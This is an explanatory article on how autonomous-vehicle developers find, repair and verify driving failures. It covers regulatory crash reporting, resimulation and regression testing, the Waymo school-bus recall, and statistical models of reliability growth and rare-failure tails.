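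Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes the Critic as covering traffic law, safety and smaller matters such as braking comfort. Waymo argues that without a good Critic, it would risk relying on its driving software to evaluate itself. Feedback from riders and local communities is another source of events.

Some failures may go undetected even with the Critic in place. According to Waymo's December post, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. If that model can't recognise an unusual flare or a flagman's gesture, the car may ignore it, the simulator may not reproduce it correctly, and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo's posts are the company's own account, and they don't report the Critic's recall or false alarm rate.

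### When the definition is at fault

A developer can miss its own failures because of a shared blind spot or because its definition of good driving is wrong. In the San Antonio flood, a detector that checked whether the car slowed for standing water would have recorded a success, because the rule that slowing was enough was itself wrong.

The usual triggers may also miss cars that obstruct emergency services. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that on 8 July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances. A car that stops gently in front of a fire station, without speeding or hitting anyone, might not set off any trigger, even though the people it delays notice at once.

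Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded such violations independently of the company. NHTSA now plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. That would give developers at least a partial definition of good driving that they hadn't written themselves.

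### What the US crash reports contain

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under a standing general order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025, and the agency decided in May 2026 to keep it in its current form. It applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are in use, and to Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed under a human driver's constant supervision:

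| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car was alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

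A crash qualifies only if the system was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Pony.ai's crash would qualify even though the driving system had already shut down. A car that touches nothing still counts as involved if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, even if it hasn't verified the report.

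The order has large gaps as a source for issue extraction. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to add total mileage, because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects and not to compare companies. Without mileage, nobody can turn the reports into a crash rate. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the written account of a crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. An outsider would need both to group crashes by cause.

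Rule changes also affect the counts. The $1,000 threshold removed many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a stationary car, so a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't by itself show that the cars improved. NHTSA adds that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

By contrast, the continuous monitoring that the United Nations rules require can cover events that never become crashes.

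### Why California stopped counting interventions

For years, California required companies to report every *disengagement* during testing, meaning each time the driving system switched off because of a failure or a test driver took over for safety. Miles per disengagement depended heavily on each company's instructions to its drivers, but journalists and investors often used it to rank companies.

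Suppose two companies test identical software for 10,000 miles each. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 20 times. The other tells them to wait until a collision seems likely, and they take over 4 times. The second company appears five times better, although its testing is more dangerous. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easier roads. The requirement didn't apply to cars in commercial service.

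The California DMV ended these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The regulations it announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) instead require companies to report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. Companies must also report crashes under every type of permit.

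The new measures are more specific, but each has a gap. A takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degraded performance. If the equipment works but the software misjudges a cut-in with high confidence, the company may decide that the takeover doesn't qualify. The reports could then omit the kind of failure that ISO 21448 covers.

The definition of an immobilised vehicle is also narrow, covering only a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. Fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power failure would have met the new definition, because in the other cases the car drove on by itself. Many of those other stops may still have blocked a street for several minutes. Companies must report how long each qualifying stop lasted and whether it obstructed an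 emergency vehicle, which the DMV previously had to learn from news reports and social media.

### Tickets, complaints and the problems nobody reports

California police officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous, and the DMV can ask for video and data on speed, braking and steering. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety, says in ABC7 News's *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that keeping score might be enough to motivate it. Developers can also use the notices to correct their definition of good driving, because officers apply the law rather than the developer's interpretation of it. However, police see only a small part of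 the driving, mostly on busy streets.

Complaints and outside cameras have similar limits, but developers can use them to estimate how much an internal detector misses. Suppose a developer's detector has found 60 issues, including 12 of the 20 that outsiders reported. Its recall is then about 60% (12 of 20), so the 60 issues it found imply a total of about 100. The detector and the outsiders have found 68 different issues between them, which leaves about 32 that nobody has found.

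With only 20 outside reports, the detector's recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the total number of issues between about 74 and 166. The calculation also assumes that outsiders and the detector find issues independently. Both tend to pick up violent braking, so the overlap is probably too large and the true number of hidden issues is probably higher than estimated. The developer also has to count an outside report as an issue even when its own rules say that the car behaved correctly. If it dismisses a report that the detector missed, such as one of a car waiting in front of a fire station, the estimated recall goes up.

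## How does a developer know that a fix worked?

Engineers have to test a fix as well as the fault it is meant to remove. Suppose the car in the motorway near miss was closing on the van at 10 m/s, and the low sun lengthened the car's reaction time from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. Engineers retrain the software to detect vehicles against glare, then check whether the near miss would still happen.

### Running the event again

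*Resimulation* means running new software in a simulated copy of a recorded event. In the cut-in, the braking formula shows that a car that reacts in 1 second needs a gap of 18.3 metres. The recorded car had 2 metres to spare, so its gap was 20.3 metres. If the new version reacts in 0.5 seconds, it needs 13.3 metres and should finish 7 metres behind the van.

Engineers should run the old software in the copy first. If it reacts on time there, the copy lacks whatever caused the fault, perhaps because the simulated sun doesn't dazzle the camera. In that case, a good result from the new version wouldn't show that the fix worked.

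They also need enough runs. On the road, the car reacted late in 6% of cut-ins against a low sun. If the old version fails equally often in simulation, a fix that changed nothing would still have a 54% chance of producing ten clean runs. It takes 49 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

### When the new software departs from the recording

The easiest way to recreate an event is a *log replay*, in which the software receives the recorded sensor data and every other vehicle follows its recorded path. As in a silent comparison, this works only until the new software acts differently from the old, because the other drivers are still responding to the old software.

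Suppose another car was following 12 metres behind, and its driver saw the brake lights and braked equally hard 1 second later. Both cars slowed by 10 m/s, so the gap shrank by 10 metres, to 2 metres. In the replay, the new version brakes half a second sooner, but the recorded driver still brakes at the recorded moment, which is now 1.5 seconds later. Avoiding a rear-end collision would now take a gap of more than 15 metres, so the cars collide. A real driver would have seen the brake lights sooner too and kept the 2-metre gap.

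A replay can also hide a failure. Suppose the old version drove past a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb, and the new version slows down. A real pedestrian might take that as an invitation to cross, but the recorded one keeps waiting.

The sensor data also become outdated. The new version ends up 5 metres further back than the car that made the recording, so the recorded images show the van from the wrong place.

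Engineers can limit the replay to the first moments after the software departs from the log. Alternatively, they can simulate how other drivers would respond and generate sensor data for the car's new position, but each of these additions is another model that may be wrong. Running the old and new software in the same simulator helps, because some of the simulator's errors affect both versions equally.

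### From one event to a set of tests

A fix may work only for the recorded event. Engineers therefore vary the gap, the closing speed, the height of the sun and the colour of the van. Five values of each give 625 scenarios. Engineers should withhold some of these from the people adjusting the software. If those people tune it until it passes every scenario, none are left to test whether it can handle new ones.

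The set also needs scenes in which the new behaviour would be wrong. A car that detects more vehicles against glare may also brake for reflections on an empty road.

Afterwards the scenarios become *regression tests*, which engineers rerun on every later release. They should compare the margins as well as the pass/fail results. If the car once finished 7 metres behind the van and now finishes half a metre behind it, it passed both times, but its reaction has become much slower.

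A large collection of tests produces false alarms. If 5,000 tests each have a 0.1% chance of failing at random, about five will fail on every release. Rerunning a failed test and accepting a pass can hide a real fault, because a fault that appears in 20% of runs has an 80% chance of not appearing in the rerun.

### Retraining on failures

Engineers can change the car's behaviour by rewriting a rule or by retraining a network on different data. A rule is easier to inspect. Retraining can correct behaviour that nobody knows how to write as a rule, but it can also alter how the car drives in scenes unrelated to the failure.

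An early experiment combined retraining with the search methods used in stress testing. In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) trained a cruise-control program, searched for dangerous situations and stored them in a library. Half of the scenarios in the next round of training came from this library, with more weight given to searches of recent versions of the program. They report far fewer collisions, but only on a straight simulated road where the program controlled nothing but speed.

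Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DTCCL*, started from real takeovers on driverless buses in China. Buses on fixed routes tend to fail at the same places, such as unprotected left turns, so the same failure may return every day. The method has four steps:

1. The bus saves a recording when a driver takes over from the software and stays in control.
2. The researchers replay the event with the original planner. Many takeovers have nothing to do with bad planning, so they kept only the 756 cases in which the planner consistently failed.
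3. A program makes safe and unsafe variants of each case. For a safe one, it shifts the bus slightly or removes vehicles that don't affect it. For an unsafe one, it might insert a braking vehicle ahead or push the bus into a collision.
4. The planner learns from the driver's corrections in the original cases and safe variants. It also learns to tell safe variants from unsafe ones, and a penalty discourages it from departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

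The comparison of variants is called *contrastive learning*. The network turns each scene into a list of numbers, and training tries to make

−log [exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ))]

as small as possible. Here s₁ is the similarity between the original scene and its safe variant, s₂ is its similarity to the unsafe one, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates them. With τ at 0.5, equal similarities give 0.69, while similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.26. The network therefore learns to treat a scene with a small but dangerous difference as a different kind of scene.

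The researchers tested four planners in simulated copies of more than 2,500 past takeovers. Other vehicles could respond to the bus, and higher scores are better:

| Planner | Overall | Collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.56 | 94.61 | 42.87 | 41.08 |
| Retrained directly on the failures | 51.53 | 94.49 | 60.04 | 44.50 |
| Retrained with safe variants added | 51.23 | 94.05 | 60.72 | 37.74 |
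| Full method | 69.66 | 96.48 | 85.67 | 75.42 |

The abstract reports 48.6% better planning than direct retraining, but elsewhere the paper gives 48.6% as the improvement over the original planner. Neither claim matches the scores, because the full method scored 35% higher than direct retraining and 56% higher than the original planner.

Most of the gain came from progress and from keeping more time before a possible collision. Direct retraining raised the overall score but not the collision score, so a developer who looked only at the total could have mistaken the retraining for a safety repair. Yang and colleagues don't state whether the 756 training cases were among the test scenarios. If they were, part of the gain may come from training on the test. The study also doesn't include a count of takeovers after the buses received the new planner, which would be the most direct evidence that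 the repair worked.

A more recent system tries to find out why each decision went wrong. In Xiaomi EV's *DriveFoundry* (2026), the car proposes several possible actions, scores them and picks one. A bad decision can lose value in two ways:

total loss = (best possible action − best proposed action) + (best proposed action − chosen action).

Suppose the best possible action is worth 10, the best one the car proposed is worth 8, and the car chose one worth 5. It lost 2 because it did not propose the best possible action and 3 because it did not choose the best action it proposed. Reducing the first loss requires training examples with better actions, and reducing the second requires better judgements of the actions the car already proposes. The true values are unknown in practice, so the system has to estimate them.

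A language model that can interpret images helps label the failures, and experts correct the labels. The driving model then trains on the corrections and a sample of older data, which helps preserve what it could already do.

Xiaomi compared its model's planned paths with recorded driving, and the model had the smallest error of those tested on the first measure reported. In a simulator called AlpaSim, it had fewer close encounters and left the road less often than a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, but it made less progress and had a lower overall score. Tests in real vehicles showed that the model could run in a car. None of these headline results measures the share of corrected failures that stayed corrected.

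### Releasing the repair in stages

After simulation, a developer can install the new version in part of the fleet and compare those cars with the rest. Both groups drive in the same weeks, so a holiday or a storm affects them equally. A fault that makes cars stop for no reason several times a day would show up quickly.

A staged release, in which only part of the fleet gets an update at first, limits the damage from a bad update, but it can't prove in a few days that a rare fault has gone. If a whole fleet breaks a certain rule 1.5 times a week, a tenth of it would be expected to do so 0.15 times. That tenth would have a week with no violations 86% of the time even if the new version were no better.

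The developer also has to decide whether to let the cars keep encountering the dangerous situation in the meantime. In the construction-zone recall, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. According to its report to NHTSA, it began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. Waymo made a different choice about school buses.

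### The school bus update, August to December 2025

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, drivers must generally stop and stay stopped while children get on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars drove on.

The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

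The rule about priority vehicles and the new prediction method could cause this failure together even if neither was faulty on its own. The rule was already in place, and the new method may have been better in most traffic. The car would have passed a regression test that ended once it stopped. To catch the failure, the test had to place the bus where the car's software might classify it as blocking the road, and continue until the bus folded its arm.

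Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report from Atlanta. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped at a side street on the same date and then drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

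Most of the public evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A city without such cameras could have had as many violations but recorded few of them.

In October, Waymo's engineers found out why more cars were passing stopped buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo says it validated the change, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the update, which also included other improvements around buses, cars no longer treated clearing the way as more important than staying stopped for a school bus.

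The school district heard on 5 November that updates were in place. On 20 November, its lawyer wrote that there had been five more violations since then and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Some of the five may have involved cars without the update, so they are only weak evidence that the update didn't work.

Waymo refused to suspend service. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient. On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It listed the November update, which it had already installed, as the remedy.

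School Transportation News reported that in early December the district supplied seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. In a statement to The Independent (*Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*), Waymo described this work as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Even if the session was also a test, a good result in a car park would not have covered traffic, darkness or a bus seen from a side street.

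The violations continued. On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed but apparently didn't stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus. Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update.

### A car that asked for help

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus on a four-lane street in Austin that had a turning lane but no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

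The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then sent a question to a remote helper: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. The helper, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the bus's arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

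This is the same failure event as in September, but the sequence was different. The car had stopped and sent the helper a question about the right thing. A test of the driving software alone could have counted the stop as a success, and a resimulation would have needed to include the helper's answer.

A fix for this event might change what helpers see, how Waymo trains them, or what the car does when a helper's answer contradicts its cameras. Each change needs a separate test. Waymo could send helpers recorded scenes with known answers and count their mistakes. In an invented example, cars meet 2,000 stopped buses a week, ask helpers about 10% of them, and receive a wrong "No" to 0.5% of those questions. The wrong answers cause one violation a week even if the driving software makes no mistakes of its own.

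In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says "it's fixed". He also asks whether Waymo's cars had been passing school buses all along. If the behaviour was new, he argues, safe miles driven with earlier software did not predict how the new software would behave around buses. Waymo's recall report dates the behaviour to the August release, which supports the view that it was new.

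### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA closed that investigation in favour of the query, which will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

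Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true if the later incidents occurred mainly between November and March and further changes then stopped them. In that case, the November update still didn't end the problem by itself.

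Violations continued after the update reached every affected car, and at least one involved a wrong answer from a person, but this doesn't establish that the original fault survived. The update may have stopped cars from giving way to priority vehicles at the wrong moment, as Waymo intended, while cars kept passing buses for other reasons. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of the January incident, and NHTSA has not ruled on the remedy. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) later reported that investigators were still assessing whether the update had worked.

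### Why the counts differ

The published numbers cover different places, dates and causes:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | NHTSA |
| 19 | Austin violations known in early December 2025 | The Straits Times |
| 24 | Austin violations known by mid-January 2026 | School Transportation News |
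| 6 | Atlanta violations, May to early December 2025 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) |
| 9 | Atlanta violations, May 2025 to late January 2026 | Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* |

Waymo's count of 12 is lower partly because it leaves out violations with other causes and events without a citation, such as the first one in September. The Austin count includes every recorded violation, whatever the cause. Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before the August release, and the recalled software can't have caused any violations in those months.

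News reports from November 2026 still listed 19 incidents for Austin and 6 for Atlanta, although both districts had recorded more by January. NHTSA's total is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its "majority" means 11 incidents out of 20 or 90 out of 100.

The vehicle counts changed too. NHTSA estimated 2,000 vehicles when it opened its first investigation. The recall covered 3,067, a count based on Waymo's records of which driverless cars had run the affected software. The query covers 2,895, possibly because some cars have since left the fleet, but the published accounts contain no explanation for the drop.

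### How long a clean record has to be

Up to 20 November 2025, Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 school bus violations a week in Austin during the school year, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. If violations occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of having none in t weeks is

exp(−λt).

With λ = 1.5 a week, two clean weeks have a probability of exp(−3), or 5%, if nothing has improved. Two clean weeks are therefore fair evidence of some improvement but poor evidence of a large one, because halving the rate to 0.75 a week would produce them 22% of the time.

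To show a 90% reduction, the developer has to rule out any rate above 0.15 a week. Setting exp(−0.15t) = 0.05 gives t = 3 / 0.15, or 20 weeks. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Reduction to show with 95% confidence | Highest weekly rate allowed | Clean weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.015 | 200 |

If one violation occurs during the test, showing a 90% reduction takes about 32 weeks instead of 20. The test is also hard to pass, because a repair that cuts the rate by exactly 90% would still produce three violations in 20 weeks on average. A repair has to remove more than 99% of violations to have an 80% chance of 20 weeks without one.

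All these figures assume that the cars meet as many stopped buses each week as before, so weeks without school don't count. If the fleet doubles, 10 weeks provide as much evidence as 20 did. If Waymo keeps its cars away from bus routes, violations fall even if the cars handle stopped buses no better. The starting rate is also uncertain because it is based on about 20 violations. The true rate could plausibly have been from 0.9 to 2.3 a week.

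The Austin figures allow a rough check of whether violations fell after the update. The district had issued 20 citations by 1 December and counted 24 violations by 14 January, so there were about four more. Allowing two weeks for holidays, the buses ran for about 4.3 weeks, in which the old rate would have produced 6.4 violations. If the update had changed nothing, there would still have been a 23% chance of four or fewer. Waymo's claim of a material improvement may be right, but there is too little data here to confirm it. The figures are evidence against a 90% reduction, which would have left only about a 0.4% chance of four or more violations.

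The quiet period since March is stronger evidence. The end of March to 9 November is about 32 weeks, or 20 school weeks if summer holidays took up 12. If exposure stayed at its old level, a clean record over those weeks would support a reduction of about 90% in Austin. But Waymo's statement was about citations, and its first known event never led to one. The record would have to include every violation caught on bus cameras, as well as violations in cities where few buses have cameras.

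A rate per encounter would be better than a rate per week. In January, Waymo said its cars dealt with thousands of school buses a week across the country, but it gave no figure for Austin. Without one, nobody outside the company can check its claim that the updated cars do better than human drivers. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 194 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's 1.5 a week was about 0.8% of that, so its cars were worse than other drivers if they made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse, which would put their share near 0.08%.

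## Does repeating the cycle make a system safer?

A developer can keep repairing faults without making the whole system much safer, because new ones may appear just as fast. To judge the cycle as a whole, engineers have to track every kind of failure and compare the total with the distance the cars have driven.

### Reliability growth

The optimistic view comes from *reliability growth* models, which describe machines and software that improve as people fix their faults. A common one is

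N(t) = a·t^b,

where N(t) is the total number of failures after t miles and a sets the scale. If b is 1, failures accumulate in proportion to mileage and the system isn't improving. If b is below 1, they accumulate more and more slowly. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve:

rate = a·b·t^(b−1).

Doubling the mileage multiplies the rate by 2^(b−1). With b at 0.6, that is 2^(−0.4) = 0.76, so each doubling cuts the rate by about 24%. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures in its first million miles:

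| Miles driven | Total failures | Average per million miles | Current rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 million | 152 | 76 | 45 |
| 10 million | 398 | 40 | 24 |
| 100 million | 1,585 | 16 | 9.5 |

The average failure rate since the start makes the current cars look worse than they are, because it includes failures that engineers have already fixed. Progress also requires more and more driving. At this pace, cutting the failure rate by 90% takes 316 times the mileage.

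### Test cars in California

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fitted several growth curves to 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles, and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony.ai's fell from 10 to 0.1, but its early figure came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6.

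Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, grouped the same events by month and allowed for counts that vary more than independent events would:

| Company | Disengagements | Change in rate per month | Clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% | Falling |
| Pony.ai | 43 | −13.6% | Falling |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo's apparent improvement is uncertain, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a 47% fall to a 13% rise over a year. Even the clear trends may not come from changes to the software, since a company can also change its routes or its instructions to test drivers.

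Broader incident data are no more conclusive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that incidents per million autonomous miles driven in California fell slightly between December 2020 and November 2024. If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least that strong would have appeared by chance about 27% of the time. The calculation also included incidents from several jurisdictions but only miles driven in California.

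### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman argues that fixing failures one by one may never make a car safe enough. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Its developer drives a billion miles and fixes every kind of surprise that occurs.

If there are 100 equally common kinds, each occurs about ten times during testing, and the developer can fix nearly all of them. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once every 100 billion miles, and testing reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing that 1% raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The same calculation gives the values between Koopman's two examples:

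| Kinds of surprise | Share seen in a billion miles | Miles between surprises after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million |

All four cars start out equally dangerous, and the table assumes that every fix works and causes no new faults. The cars differ only in how many kinds of surprise the danger is spread across. The car with 100,000 kinds has a heavy tail of rare dangers.

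The weakest assumption in the example is that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Teaching a car to slow down for any object it can't identify might handle ladders, mattresses and escaped horses at once. If each fix covered 100 of the 100,000 kinds, the car would do as well as one facing 1,000 kinds, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. So the dispute is largely about how many kinds of surprise each fix removes.

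In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives reasons to expect that repeating the cycle often won't make a system safer. Many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. A fix that treats the two scenes alike would be wrong in one of them. Koopman adds that retraining may fail to correct even a known fault.

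These examples make a heavy tail plausible but don't measure it, and Koopman put a question mark after the term in his 2018 slides. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that cars need to detect unfamiliar situations and remain safe in them. Koopman considers remote helpers essential for today's robotaxis, although a car can benefit from them only if it can detect when it needs help.

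Reliability growth and the heavy tail can also describe the same fleet. If engineers fix each kind of failure after it first appears, N(t) counts the kinds seen so far. With 100,000 equally rare kinds, N(t) rises almost linearly over a billion miles, so b stays very close to 1. A mixture of common and rare kinds can give a lower b. If b stays near 1 even though the fixes work, the developer has reason to suspect a heavy tail.

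### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate how much of the danger remains unseen from the failures they have already recorded. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next event will be of an unseen kind:

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events.

If a fleet has recorded 200 failures, and 30 kinds of failure have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. This is because any of the 200 failures could have been the last to occur, and it would have been of a new kind only if no other failure was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of them.

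If the 200 failures occurred over 10 million miles, the fleet fails 20 times per million miles. About 15% of those failures, or 3 per million miles, would remain even if engineers fixed every kind they had seen. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, a billion miles produces about 1,000 surprises, and about 990 of them are of a kind seen only once. The estimated share of failures that would remain is then 99%, which is correct, because fixing the kinds already seen would prevent almost none of the later failures.

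The estimate works only if the system stays the same while engineers collect the events. If they fix each fault as soon as it appears, no kind of failure can occur twice, and the estimate rises towards 100% even as the car improves. The estimate also depends on how finely they sort the failures. If they decide that ten of the 30 single failures belong to kinds already on the list, it falls to 10%.

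*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine-learning systems by setting a minimum number of examples for each situation. Engineers can then estimate how often a system will meet situations that are new or for which it has too little data. Neither version measures harm, so an unseen 15% could lead to awkward stops or fatal crashes.

### Changes that undo the progress

Growth curves and Good–Turing estimates both assume that the future will resemble the period when the data were collected. Expanding into new areas breaks this assumption. Suppose a fleet with 10 failures per million miles enters a new city, where it has 30 per million, and drives 20% of its miles there. Its overall rate rises to 14. With b at 0.6, the fleet's cumulative mileage would have to reach 2.3 times its previous total to bring the rate back to 10.

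New vehicles have similar effects, because a sensor in a different position gives the software a different view. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it expands to a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases software that affects safety. It states that each new location brings new uncertainty and risk. Traffic can also change where a fleet already operates, for instance when a city introduces a new kind of road layout.

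Software releases can add faults as well as remove them, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. Suppose each release removes 20% of failures but introduces faults that cause two more per million miles. A rate of 50 failures per million miles would fall to 42 after one release and 35.6 after the next. However many times the team repeated the cycle, the rate would never fall below 10, because at that point the 20% removed equals the two added. If each release added one failure per million miles instead of two, the limit would be 5.

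### Waymo's crash record

The largest public record of driverless crashes comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
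| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The ranges reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, not uncertainty in the human rates.

Waymo bases the human crash rates on police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off air bags.

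The estimated safety benefit depends heavily on the human baseline. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% lower than the human rate of 6.71. In Los Angeles, they had 0.86, 65% lower than the human rate of 2.49. Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from the human rates.

Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's miles come from many versions of the software.

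Combining all versions can also hide a recent decline in safety. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported just over 220 million total miles at the end of March, so the next three months added about 51 million. If the injury rate had doubled during those months, the overall rate would have risen by only about 19%.

### Independent checks

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, analysed Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024. It reports that, compared with human drivers, the cars had 68% fewer crashes that a person would typically report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own.

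The 68% figure is based on only 64 crashes, so chance alone gives it a range of about 59% to 75%. Researchers also had to judge which minor collisions a person would have reported. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS did its own analysis but relied on the company's mileage and crash reports.

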